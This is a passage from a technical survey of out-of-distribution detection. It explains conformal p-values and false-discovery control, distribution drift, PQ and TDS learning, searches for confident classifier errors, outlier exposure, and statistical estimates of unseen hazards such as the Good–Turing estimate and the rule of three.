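| Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| Nearest neighbours, classifier's features | 64.4% | 25.8% |
| Nearest neighbours, untuned DINOv2 features | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 64.3% | 2.5% |

The MSP missed 39% of images from other domains, which should be trivial to detect. For a network trained on satellite images, it missed 50% of images from other domains but only 41% of images of held-out land types. For a network trained on images of colon tissue, it missed 38% of handwritten digits and 96% of textures, but only 3% of chest X-rays.

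However, collapse can't be complete. The Mahalanobis score uses the same network's features and missed far fewer images from other domains. For colon tissue, it missed 12.5%, compared with 53.0% for the MSP. The features must therefore retain a good deal of information about the domain, and part of the failure comes from scores that don't use it.

The domain filter in the last row is Yang and colleagues' remedy. It first compares an input with the training images using DINOv2's features, and flags anything farther away than 99% of the training images. Inputs that pass go to an ordinary detector based on the classifier. The filter adds about 1% in false alarms and nearly eliminates misses from other domains, provided the training images resemble one another. The rock dataset contained outliers, such as a picture of a marble countertop, which raised the filter's threshold so much that the combined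 detector still missed 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the threshold to cover 98% of training images reduced that to 27.9%.

New classes from the same domain remain harder to detect than inputs from other domains. They are also the more likely problem for a pathology system, which will sooner receive an image of an unfamiliar disease than an image from another domain, such as a house number. Every detector in the table caught less than half of the held-out classes. DINOv2's features were the best at recognising inputs from another domain but the worst at recognising new classes. The filter had almost no effect on the detection of new classes because images of the held-out classes belong to the same domain.

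## What statistical guarantees cover and what they leave out

Detectors based on likelihood, features or confidence can all miss novel inputs, but a developer can still guarantee a low false-alarm rate with any of them. The guarantee comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns any model's output into statements with a known error rate. In OOD detection, it converts a detector's score into a p-value, which measures how surprising the score would be for an ID input.

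### Conformal p-values

The developer first holds out n ID inputs, which must play no part in fitting the score. Conformal methods usually let a higher score mean a more abnormal input. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs that score at least as high as x) / (n + 1)

Suppose a developer holds out 999 photographs of cats and dogs, and 4 of them score at least as high as a new photograph. The new photograph's p-value is (1 + 4)/1,000 = 0.005. The detector flags an input if p ≤ α. Here α is the allowed false-alarm rate, whereas in the learning theorems it was the base rate. With α = 0.05, the detector flags this photograph.

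The guarantee holds if the new photograph is ID and all 1,000 photographs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution, for example, are exchangeable. If no two scores are equal, the p-value is the new photograph's rank from the top, divided by 1,000. Each rank is equally likely, so the probability of a rank in the top 50, and therefore of a false alarm, is 50/1,000, or 5%. Ties can only raise p-values, so the false-alarm rate is never above 5%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, credit Vovk and colleagues with the general result that the false-alarm rate is at most α and, without ties, at least α − 1/(n + 1).

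The proof works for any score, however poor, so the guarantee doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. If the score is a random number that ignores the photograph, the detector still flags 5% of cats and dogs, but it also flags only 5% of aeroplanes and misses the other 95%. A score that rates every aeroplane as more normal than any cat or dog has the same false-alarm rate and misses every aeroplane. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) uses a stronger result, that without ties the joint distribution of the p-values of a whole batch of ID inputs is the same for every score and every ID distribution.

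The held-out inputs also have to be ID, which is hard to ensure in practice. Suppose 50 of the 999 are unnoticed OOD inputs, and the score is good enough to rank all 50 above every ID input. With α = 0.02, a new input has to rank in the top 20 to trigger an alarm. A new OOD input of the same kind is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51, so the detector flags it with a probability of only 20/51, or about 39%. With clean held-out data, the detector would flag every such input.

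Bashari and colleagues found this pattern on nine datasets, where contamination lowered both false alarms and power. If the contaminating inputs score lower than ID inputs, false alarms can exceed α. Deleting the highest-scoring held-out inputs isn't safe, since it also removes unusual ID inputs and makes later ones look too surprising. Bashari and colleagues propose having people check a small number of the highest-scoring inputs, such as 50, and deleting only those that are OOD.

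### What the guarantee averages over

The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over possible held-out samples, but a developer normally draws one sample and keeps using it. With 99 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, the detector flags any input that scores above the fifth-highest of them. If that fifth-highest score is unusually low, the false-alarm rate stays too high for as long as the threshold is in use. About one sample in twenty gives a rate above 9%, or above 6.2% with 999 held-out inputs.

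Statisticians call the average guarantee marginal validity. A stronger guarantee, calibration-conditional validity, requires the false-alarm bound to hold for the particular held-out sample drawn, except with a small probability δ. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) studies a method by Bates and colleagues that achieves this by raising the p-values. With 1,000 held-out inputs and δ = 0.10, the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.0010 to 0.0046.

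The guaranteed false-alarm rate is also an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of a hospital's scans come from one scanner and 10% from another. A detector that flags 2% of ID scans from the first and 32% from the second has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%, as guaranteed, but is nearly useless for the second scanner.

Misses can depend on context too. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, consider inputs that are common overall but unusual in their context, such as a payment that is strange for a particular group of customers. Their method gives more weight to reference data from similar contexts. This reduces the effective sample size, so they also use the unlabelled test inputs to estimate what is normal in each context. The p-values are still valid only on average, and the guarantee for a whole batch also assumes that the reference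 and test data have the same mix of contexts.

### False alarms and false discoveries

The person who investigates the alarms may care less about the false-alarm rate than about the false discovery proportion, the share of flagged inputs that are ID. Its average is the false discovery rate (FDR), which can be far higher than the false-alarm rate. When OOD inputs are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false.

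The standard way to control the FDR at level α is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which examines a batch of m inputs together. It sorts their p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose a batch of five has p-values of 0.005, 0.03, 0.05, 0.40 and 0.70, and α = 0.10. The limits αk/m are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the procedure flags the first three inputs.

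All the p-values in a batch depend on the same held-out sample, so they aren't independent. Bates and colleagues proved in 2023 that the procedure still keeps the FDR at or below α.

This is again a guarantee about an average. If nine batches in ten produce no false discoveries and the tenth produces only false ones, the FDR is 10%, even though every discovery in the tenth batch is wrong. Song and colleagues also point out that the guarantee fails if users raise α after seeing too few discoveries. They instead compute an upper bound on the false discovery proportion in the batch at hand. The bound holds at every threshold at once with a chosen probability, such as 90%, so users can choose the threshold after seeing the data. To compute it, they simulate the p-values of ID inputs, which is possible because the joint distribution of these p-values is known whatever the score.

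### How much power remains

A detector that never flags anything has no false alarms and no false discoveries. Hennhöfer and Preisach therefore ask how much power remains when a developer applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values.

The number of held-out inputs, n, limits what the procedure can detect, because no p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1). In a batch of m inputs, the procedure can flag k of them only if this minimum is at most αk/m, so k must be at least m/(α(n + 1)). With 1,000 held-out inputs, a batch of 1,000 and α = 0.10, it must flag at least ten inputs or none. A perfect score finds every OOD input if the batch contains ten, but its power is only 3.1% if the batch contains five, because at least five ID inputs would also need very small p-values by chance. Holding out 1,999 inputs instead of 1,000 raises that power to 100%.

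The choice of score also limits power, and AUROC is a poor guide to that limit. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores that both have an AUROC of 0.9, using 1,000 held-out inputs and batches of 1,000 inputs, 50 of them OOD. One score had a power of 0.02% and the other 49.5%. To flag 50 inputs at α = 0.10, the procedure needs their p-values to be at most 0.005, so power depends on how many OOD inputs score above 99.5% of ID inputs. That share is 4.4% for the first score and 55.5% for the second. The first score separates OOD from ID inputs better in the rest of the ranking, which raises its AUROC but not its power.

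Results on real data were similar. Hennhöfer and Preisach tested three detectors on eight tabular datasets, with 2,000 held-out inputs and five anomalies in each batch of 100. Power was below 15% for 17 of the 24 detector-dataset pairs. One detector had an AUROC of 0.970 but a power of 4.2% on handwritten digits, while another had an AUROC of 0.867 and a power of 33.5% on satellite data. Across all pairs, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the share of anomalies scoring above 99.5% of ID inputs. Measuring that share requires labelled anomalies, which developers often lack.

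The chance of flagging an anomaly also depends on batch size. When each batch contained a single anomaly, the median chance of flagging it fell from 22–33% in batches of 10 to 4–9% in batches of 100, depending on the detector. The anomaly and its p-value were the same in both cases, and only the number of ID inputs in the batch differed.

Calibration-conditional validity reduces power further. One simulation used a good score (AUROC 0.983), 1,000 held-out inputs and a batch of 1,000 containing 50 anomalies. The ordinary procedure had a power of 56%, but its FDR exceeded the allowed 10% for 31% of the sets of held-out inputs. Adjusting the p-values with δ = 0.10 cut that share to at most 2%, but power fell to 0.1%. With 5,000 held-out inputs, power was 48% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

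These limits apply to one combination of p-values and testing procedure, and other procedures can relax some of them. A detector that flags inputs one at a time at a fixed p-value threshold doesn't have the batch problem, but it controls only false alarms.

### When the ID data drift

All these guarantees require new ID inputs to be exchangeable with the held-out ones, and drift breaks this assumption. Suppose ID scores follow a standard normal distribution when the developer sets the threshold for 10% false alarms. If the standard deviation later rises from 1 to 1.5, the same threshold flags about 20% of ID inputs.

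*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Balachandran, 2026), a study by a single independent researcher, measured a mismatch of this size across 96 combinations of networks and datasets from vision, text and scanned documents. Detectors with thresholds set on training data for 10% false alarms flagged 19.4% of ID test inputs. Setting the thresholds on held-out test inputs brought this down to 10.0%. The features were more spread out on test inputs than on training data. Correcting only their averages made no difference, but correcting both averages and spreads with the true values removed about 75% of the excess false alarms.

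At least some of this excess probably comes from a network fitting its training images more closely than new ones, rather than from a change in the world. The study includes CIFAR-10, whose training and test images come from the same collection. Using inputs held out from training should avoid this difference in fit, but it would not protect against a new scanner or a change in the patients a hospital treats.

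Weighting is a partial remedy. If the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of ID input has become, weighting the held-out inputs to match the new proportions restores the false-alarm guarantee, provided the old data include every kind that now occurs. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, the old and new ID distributions shared half of their probability. With 1,000 held-out inputs and exactly correct weights, power was 17% to 23%, compared with 56% when the held-out inputs came from the new distribution. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, which requires new inputs known to be ID.

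Some detectors adapt by learning from their own decisions, for instance by adding the most abnormal inputs in each batch to a list of OOD examples. If a batch contains no OOD inputs, the detector adds unusual ID inputs instead. Similar ID inputs then look more abnormal and join the list too. Balachandran tested this on streams in which OOD inputs made up at most 10% and arrived in bursts. By the end, more than 90% of the examples on the list were ID, and AUROC fell by an average of 16 percentage points compared with the same detector without updates. A repeat with fresh random seeds gave a drop of 11 points. Judging additions against a fixed set of ID inputs, rather than against the list, prevented the collapse but didn't improve detection.

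### Drift or contamination?

A developer might instead reset the threshold using recent unlabelled inputs. Balachandran proves that all such methods are limited because ID drift and an influx of OOD inputs can look exactly the same.

Suppose α = 0.10, and the old threshold flags exactly 10% of the original ID distribution. Now consider two explanations for the next 1,000 inputs, using expected numbers:

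- **Contamination.** The ID distribution hasn't changed, but 50 of the inputs are OOD. Their scores are distributed like those of the most abnormal 10% of ID inputs. Of the 950 ID inputs, 95 score above the old threshold, as do all 50 OOD inputs.
- **Drift.** All 1,000 inputs are ID, but the ID distribution has shifted so that 145 now score above the old threshold, with the same distribution of scores as before.

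The scores are identical in both cases, so a method without labels must treat them the same way. If drift is the explanation, the method can flag at most 100 of the 1,000 inputs, so it has to raise the threshold until only 100 of the 145 highest-scoring inputs remain above it. If contamination is the explanation, those 145 are 95 ID and 50 OOD inputs with the same distribution of scores. The higher threshold then keeps the same share of each, and the power is 100/145, or 69%. With labels, the developer could keep the old threshold and catch all 50 OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

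For a contaminated share π, the general calculation is the same. Let q be the share of OOD inputs above the new threshold. The share of the original ID distribution above it is αq, so if drift is the explanation, the false-alarm rate is

(1 − π)αq + πq = q(π + α(1 − π))

This must not exceed α, which gives

q ≤ α / (π + α(1 − π))

A threshold below the old one would flag more than α of the inputs in the drift case, so it isn't allowed. With α = 0.10, the limit is 92% for π = 0.01, 69% for π = 0.05 and 53% for π = 0.10.

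Balachandran traces the idea of two indistinguishable explanations to Huber's 1965 work on robust statistical tests. He also connects it to a 2010 paper by Blanchard, Lee and Scott on novelty detection with unlabelled data, where some OOD inputs can be impossible to separate from the ID distribution. The application to drift and the simple formula for the limit appear to be new.

The limit describes the worst case. A method can do better if OOD inputs score higher than the most abnormal ID inputs, but it can't guarantee better performance without an assumption like this.

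Balachandran's own method shows how such an assumption can limit false alarms. If at most 5% of the inputs are OOD, the developer can set the threshold to flag 9.5% of the unlabelled stream. In a batch of 1,000, at least 950 inputs are then ID, so the false-alarm rate is at most 10% even if all 95 flagged inputs are ID. In the contamination example, this threshold would have a power of 95/145, or 66%. The tested version estimates the contaminated share from the data, which is valid only if drift affects the estimate more than OOD inputs that look normal do. Nobody can check that condition without labels. In the experiments where drift had inflated false alarms and at most 10% of inputs were OOD, the method had an average false-alarm rate of 4.2%, and its median power was 67% of that of a detector calibrated with labels.

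### Learning when to abstain

PQ learning, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, offers a different guarantee. P is the distribution of the training inputs and Q that of the test inputs. The learner receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled examples from Q, and returns a classifier that can answer 0, answer 1 or abstain. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, state the definition as follows. For any P and Q and any ε and δ above 0, with probability at least 1 − δ:

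- the classifier answers wrongly on at most a share ε of inputs from Q
- it abstains on at most a share ε of inputs from P

Training has to finish in a time that grows at most polynomially in 1/ε and 1/δ.

A classifier could meet the first condition by abstaining on everything or the second by answering everything, but meeting both is difficult. The definition limits abstentions on P rather than on Q because no useful limit on Q is possible if the two distributions don't overlap. The share of test inputs on which the classifier abstains is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q, a measure of how little they overlap. If P is uniform from 0 to 2 and Q from 1 to 3, this distance is 0.5, so with ε = 0.05 the classifier may abstain on up to 55% of test inputs.

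Kalai and Kanade use classifiers that divide a plane by a straight line through the origin to illustrate the need for abstention. The training inputs are a point u and its opposite, −u. The test inputs are these two points and another opposite pair, v and −v, all equally common. The labels of u and −u don't determine those of v and −v. A learner that had to label every input could be wrong on half of the test inputs, so the learner should be allowed to abstain, labeling the first pair and abstaining on the second.

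Unlabelled test inputs are also necessary. Suppose exactly one of a million equally common cells is positive, and the learner isn't told which. A thousand training examples will almost certainly all be negative. The learner has to answer on nearly all cells to satisfy the second condition, so it will probably label the positive cell negative. If it does, and every test input falls in that cell, it gets all of them wrong. A learner with access to the unlabelled test inputs can detect that they all fall in one cell and abstain there, which means abstaining on only a millionth of the training distribution. The theorems about learning from ID data alone don't give the learner this extra information.

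The guarantee requires strong assumptions. The learner must be given a class of rules that contains the true labelling rule, the training labels must be free of errors, and the same rule must label training and test inputs. PQ learning therefore covers covariate shift but not semantic shift. If every rule that fits the training data labels an aeroplane as a cat, the classifier can do the same and still satisfy the guarantee. Balachandran's limit also applies to PQ learning, because PQ learning restricts abstentions only on the original training distribution. If the ID inputs drift, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the classifier abstains on them.

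Computing time is another obstacle. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data, then repeatedly looks for another rule that agrees with the training labels but disagrees with the classifier on many test inputs. It abstains wherever the two differ. Each search requires finding the best-fitting rule for arbitrary, possibly contradictory labels, which is intractable in the worst case even for some simple classes of rules.

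Kalai and Kanade do this with an easier kind of search. Their algorithm separates the inputs that the classifier labels 0 from those it labels 1. Within each group, it looks for rules that pick out test inputs while including almost no training inputs, and abstains on whatever they pick out. The four-point example requires this split because no line through the origin has both v and −v on one side and both u and −u on the other. Within each group, a line can separate the single test point from the single training point.

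They also proved that no easier kind of search would be enough. Even for rules that check whether several conditions all hold, an efficient PQ learner would give an efficient way to learn DNF formulas, which join such rules with "or". Whether DNF formulas can be learned efficiently is a long-standing open problem.

### Rejecting a whole test set

A related model, testable learning with distribution shift (TDS learning), lets the learner reject the whole test set instead of individual inputs. If it accepts, its error on the test distribution must be at most ε, and it must accept with high probability if the training and test distributions are the same. A hospital could use a TDS learner to decide whether a classifier is safe for next month's scans. A PQ learner would decide scan by scan.

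A PQ learner can easily serve as a TDS learner. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) proved in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient TDS learner can also be turned into an efficient PQ learner if it works for every training distribution. This is surprising because PQ learning looks harder.

The proof uses the fact that a TDS learner can reject only if it detects some difference between training and test samples. When it rejects, replacing the m training inputs in a sample with test inputs, one at a time, must change its decision at some step. This gives a rule that distinguishes a single training input from a single test input with an advantage of about 1/m over chance. The algorithm combines many such rules to divide the inputs into regions. It abstains in regions where nearly all the inputs come from the test set, and uses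 the TDS learner's answers where that learner accepts. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that the algorithm can give any answer there.

One consequence is that TDS learning of halfspaces, which classify inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on, is at least as hard as learning DNF formulas if the training distribution can be anything. But Klivans and colleagues also showed that PQ learning of halfspaces becomes efficient for all training and test distributions if the learner can ask for the labels of chosen inputs before it sees the test set.

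Another way is to restrict the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives faster PQ algorithms for training inputs with a known, well-behaved distribution, such as a normal distribution or uniformly random bit strings. The algorithm looks for polynomials whose average is much larger on test inputs than on training inputs with the same predicted label. It abstains where such a polynomial is large, which removes many test inputs but few training inputs, and then repeats the search. For DNF formulas with s terms on random strings of d bits, the running time falls from roughly d^√s to d^O(log² s).

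They also allow the labelling rule to change between training and test, but the guarantee then weakens quickly. Suppose the best single rule for both distributions has an error of 1% on each, no rule has a lower error on the training data, and the learner may abstain on 10% of training inputs. The upper bound on wrong answers is then 1% + (1% + 1%)/0.10 = 21% of test inputs, plus ε. Reducing the allowed abstentions to 5% raises this to 41%.

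## How far unknown unknowns can be anticipated

Conformal p-values need a sample of ID inputs, and PQ learning needs unlabelled examples of the test inputs. Designers also want to prepare systems for inputs that nobody has collected or thought of, which many of them call "unknown unknowns". The phrase has two meanings, and a method that helps with one may not help with the other.

### Confident errors and unforeseen hazards

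Machine-learning researchers mostly use "unknown unknowns" to mean a model's confident errors. *Beat the Machine*, by Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, quotes Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, on "things we don't know we don't know", and applies the idea to wrong answers given with high confidence. Known unknowns are then wrong answers given with low confidence. In an example from Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat when the system's confidence is low but not when it is high, so confident errors go unchecked.

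A classifier can make a confident error on a class it was trained to recognise. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly in the training data, so the classifier can tell them apart without using noses or whiskers. It then labels a white dog "cat" with high confidence. "Dog" is one of its labels, so the white dog is in-distribution under the new-label definition, and a detector designed for semantic shift should accept it.

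Safety engineers use the phrase for hazards missing from the designers' analysis. The car industry has a standard for this, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), also known as ISO 21448. It covers cars that behave dangerously although nothing in them has broken, for instance because the software fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, summarise how the standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. A scenario is hazardous if it causes hazardous behaviour. The examples here are invented:

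| | Known to the designers | Unknown to the designers |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | Light rain, which the car handles well | A carnival float, for which the car stops |
| Hazardous | Low sun that blinds the camera | A mirror-sided lorry that the car takes for open road |

Designers are supposed to change the system to make known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe, and to show by testing that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Adding a mirror-sided lorry to a car's test plan makes that scenario known, but the car is no safer until someone changes its software.

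The two meanings overlap, but some cases fit only one. The car might confidently read a red light as green because of low sun, even though the designers had listed that scenario. It might also be unsure about a carnival float and brake so hard that the car behind hits it. The model made no confident error in that case, but the designers missed a hazard.

### Searching for confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues worked with a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the classifier correctly labels 95% of hate-speech pages and 95% of harmless pages, someone checking pages at random has to read about 20,000 to find one hate-speech page that it missed, and will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it flagged by mistake. Checking the pages on which the classifier is least confident finds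 errors faster, but these are not unknown unknowns, which are errors the classifier makes with high confidence.

In a game designed for this search, players recruited online submitted web addresses that they expected the classifier to get wrong, and other people judged whether it had. Players earned next to nothing for submitting an address, but up to 50 cents if the classifier got it wrong.

The rules took several attempts to get right. At first, players waited up to a few hours to learn whether they had won. Once the system showed the classifier's answer immediately, players mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were much easier to find than hate speech it had missed. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong. The final version set a separate task for each kind of error and paid players in proportion to the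 classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

In that version, 27% of the submissions for hate speech were errors, compared with 9% of pages in an ordinary check that sampled evenly across confidence levels. For a second classifier, for adult content, the figures were just over 25% and 16%. These percentages somewhat overstate the game's advantage, since players saw the classifier's answer before submitting and could drop failed attempts. The kind of error found is better evidence, because the classifier had been 100% confident in a quarter of the errors that players found, while the ordinary check found mostly near misses.

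The errors the players found also had something in common, since a new model trained on some of them classified the others fairly well. That model did badly on the errors from the ordinary check, and a model trained on those errors did badly on the ones the players found.

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated part of the search. Their method needs no access to the model's workings or training data. It starts with unlabelled inputs that the model has confidently assigned to one class, such as "cat", and a person who can give the true labels for a limited number of them.

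1. The algorithm sorts the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description.
2. It has the person label one input from each group.
3. It then keeps choosing the group with the highest sum of two numbers, the average payoff there so far and a bonus for groups it has sampled little. For images, an error pays 0.8 and a correct prediction costs 0.2.
4. As a group runs out of inputs, earlier results from it count for less. If 80 inputs remained in a group at the time of an old result and 40 remain now, that result has half its original weight.

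Choosing between groups with unknown payoffs is a multi-armed bandit problem. For a classifier trained only on black dogs and on cats that weren't black, three of the groups were white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The algorithm sampled mostly from the two groups of dogs and moved on when no chihuahuas were left.

On these images, the bandit method came closer to an ideal search than picking inputs at random, by lowest confidence, or by greatest distance from the training images. Distance from the training data is a simple OOD score, and it did worse at finding confident errors even though it used training images that the bandit method was not given.

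The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that without this it does no better than blind search. Three of their four datasets suited the assumption, because they had removed whole subgroups from the training data. In the fourth, they trained a model on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books, which is closer to what happens in practice. The algorithm also searches only the examples it receives, so it can't find a white dog if there are none among them. People can look elsewhere. A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, combines algorithmic and human search by approximating the model's confident predictions with simple rules and asking people to find exceptions.

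### When an error is a discovery

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, object that many reported "unknown unknowns" are errors that the model's confidence already predicts. A model that is 95% confident should be wrong 5% of the time, so 1,000 predictions at that confidence should include about 50 errors. If there were 80, only the extra 30 would be evidence of overconfidence. Lakkaraju and colleagues counted any error made with more than 65% confidence as an unknown unknown. Near that threshold, even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong about 35% of the time, so checking 100 predictions would yield about 35 "unknown unknowns".

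Maurer and Bennette look for overconfidence, where a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. Their search rewards an error at confidence c with log(1/(1 − c)), which is 1.0 at 65% confidence, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. It also subtracts a penalty if the errors found so far are far from most test inputs, so that the search doesn't keep returning to one cluster. On the four datasets that Lakkaraju and colleagues used, their search found overconfident errors better than earlier methods.

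The objection holds for single errors, but a model can make the expected number of errors overall and still make too many on one kind of input. Suppose the 50 expected errors are all white dogs, and the 1,000 predictions include no other white dogs. There is no excess overall, yet the model is wrong about every white dog. The search for groups is still useful because whether there is an excess depends on how the inputs are grouped. The objection is also weak for errors at 100% confidence, where the expected number is zero.

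### Training on imitations

Instead of finding the model's errors one by one, a developer can train it on stand-ins for the inputs it might meet. Outlier exposure does this with a collection of images that belong to none of the known classes. Li and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training minimises, as

L = E_ID[CE(f(x), y)] + w · E_outlier[CE(f(x′), u)]

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for the gap between the model's probabilities and a target. The target is the correct label y for an ID input x, and the uniform distribution u, which gives every label the same probability, for an outlier x′. The weight w sets how much the outliers count. If a classifier of cats and dogs gives an aeroplane a 98% probability of being a cat, the penalty is about 1.97. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the classifier gives each label 50%.

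Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure. The second was better at detecting most of the new classes they tested, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from natural photographs. It was also less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%. Outlier exposure had made its predictions less confident on a wide range of images, apparently including altered versions of classes it should have recognised. These results come from one type of network and one collection of outliers, and a smaller w might reduce accuracy less. But a developer who wants the system to handle blurred or unusual images of known classes has reason to test for this loss of accuracy before using outlier exposure.

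Developers can instead give the classifier an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the remaining 96 classes of CIFAR-100. It recognised bottles and cans as "other" because they resemble cups, but did not reliably do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A developer would normally use far more than two kinds of outlier. Using more makes a new input more likely to resemble one of them, but can't guarantee this for an input nobody imagined.

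Developers can also make synthetic outliers. One method generates feature vectors just outside the cloud of each known class, for instance between three and four standard deviations from its centre, and trains the model to reject them. Developers don't have to collect images of outliers, and the synthetic examples lie near the boundary, where they should be most useful. The method doesn't help with an unfamiliar object whose features fall inside the cloud, as those of dogs did in the network that Li and colleagues had trained on cats, aeroplanes and trucks.

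A language model can suggest names of classes that a detector might encounter but doesn't have on its list. If the list contains "dog", the model might suggest "wolf", "fox" and "coyote". A detector built on CLIP can add these names and flag an image that matches one of them better than any known class. The suggestions come from what people have written about, so this method is good for finding classes the designers forgot but much less certain to find ones nobody has recorded.

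Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024), in *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, tested a way to anticipate confident errors in text. People or GPT-3.5 examined a smaller model's errors and wrote down a possible cause. They then guessed at another cause that might produce undiscovered errors, and wrote new training examples for both. In one case, the smaller model misread a film review after "haphazard" was replaced with "thoughtless". A participant guessed that replacing "bad" with "evil" might also cause errors, and wrote a review that called the computer graphics "straight up evil".

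Retraining on these examples, which added about 2% to the training data, reduced confident errors by 19% on average. The reduction was 22% with examples from GPT-3.5 and 16% with examples from people, though people did better on some tasks. A stronger language model might do better. The instructions told participants to keep to the same topic, so their guesses stayed close to the original errors, for example by swapping one adjective for another, and were far from hazards that no one has considered.

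### What coverage could mean

It would help to know how much of the unknown a set of tests or outliers covers. When the possible types are open-ended, the share of them covered isn't a usable measure. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) point out in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* that in real traffic there is always another type of scenario to find.

A developer can make the set of possible situations finite by describing each one with a fixed list of factors, such as weather, road type and traffic. Ten factors with five values each give about 9.8 million combinations. Testing 10,000 of these covers only 0.1% of the combinations, but those 10,000 could account for 95% of the hours that people drive. Even testing every combination would not reveal the effect of a factor missing from the list.

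Weighting situations by how often they occur gives a more useful measure, the probability that the next situation is of a type already seen. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the areas in the ISO standard likewise represent numbers of scenarios rather than risk, which also depends on how often scenarios occur and how much harm they do. The standard requires developers to show "with sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptable. It suggests 16 ways to evaluate that risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of methods for generating test scenarios.

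### Estimating how much is still unseen

It seems impossible to measure the probability of something that has never happened, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way while working on German ciphers in the Second World War. Good published it in 1953. The estimate is

chance that the next case is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of cases so far and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

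The reason is that a case would have surprised someone who had seen only the rest of the record if no other case was of its type. This is true of exactly the cases whose type occurred once, which make up a share f₁/n of the record.

The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that a case is of type i, and suppose the cases are independent. After n cases, the average probability that the next one is of an unseen type is

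Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

A type occurs exactly once if one of the n cases belongs to it and the other n − 1 don't, so the expected value of f₁ is Σᵢ n pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing by n gives

Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the average probability of a surprise after n − 1 cases. When n is large, adding or removing one case hardly changes this probability.

Suppose a test car drives for 10,000 hours, and engineers classify each hour by its most unusual situation. If 40 types of situation occurred exactly once, the estimated chance that the next hour brings an unseen type is 40/10,000 = 0.4%. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive an hour a day would meet about four situations of unseen types on its first day.

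*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of this estimate at about 0.61/n. For 10,000 hours, that corresponds to a typical error of 0.8 percentage points, twice the estimate. The error in this example is much smaller than in the worst case. If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation, √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, gives a typical error of about 0.09 points.

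Most unseen situations are probably harmless. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) uses a version of the estimate that counts only the types of interest. If 3 of the 40 types are hazardous, the chance of meeting an unseen hazardous type is about 3/10,000, or one hour in 3,300.

If none of them was hazardous, this version gives zero, which is obviously too optimistic. The **rule of three** gives an upper limit instead. Suppose a hazardous event has a probability p of occurring in any hour. The probability that it doesn't occur in n independent hours is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

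(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · log(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 hours without a given event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.03% per hour, or about once in 3,300 hours. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no event in that time would have been less than 5%. The event can be as broad as "any collision", so nobody has to list the causes in advance.

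The rule requires very long tests for rare events. Showing that a system causes fewer than one collision per million hours takes about 3 million hours without a collision. A hundred cars driving day and night would need almost three and a half years. One collision in that time would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the test would have to continue.

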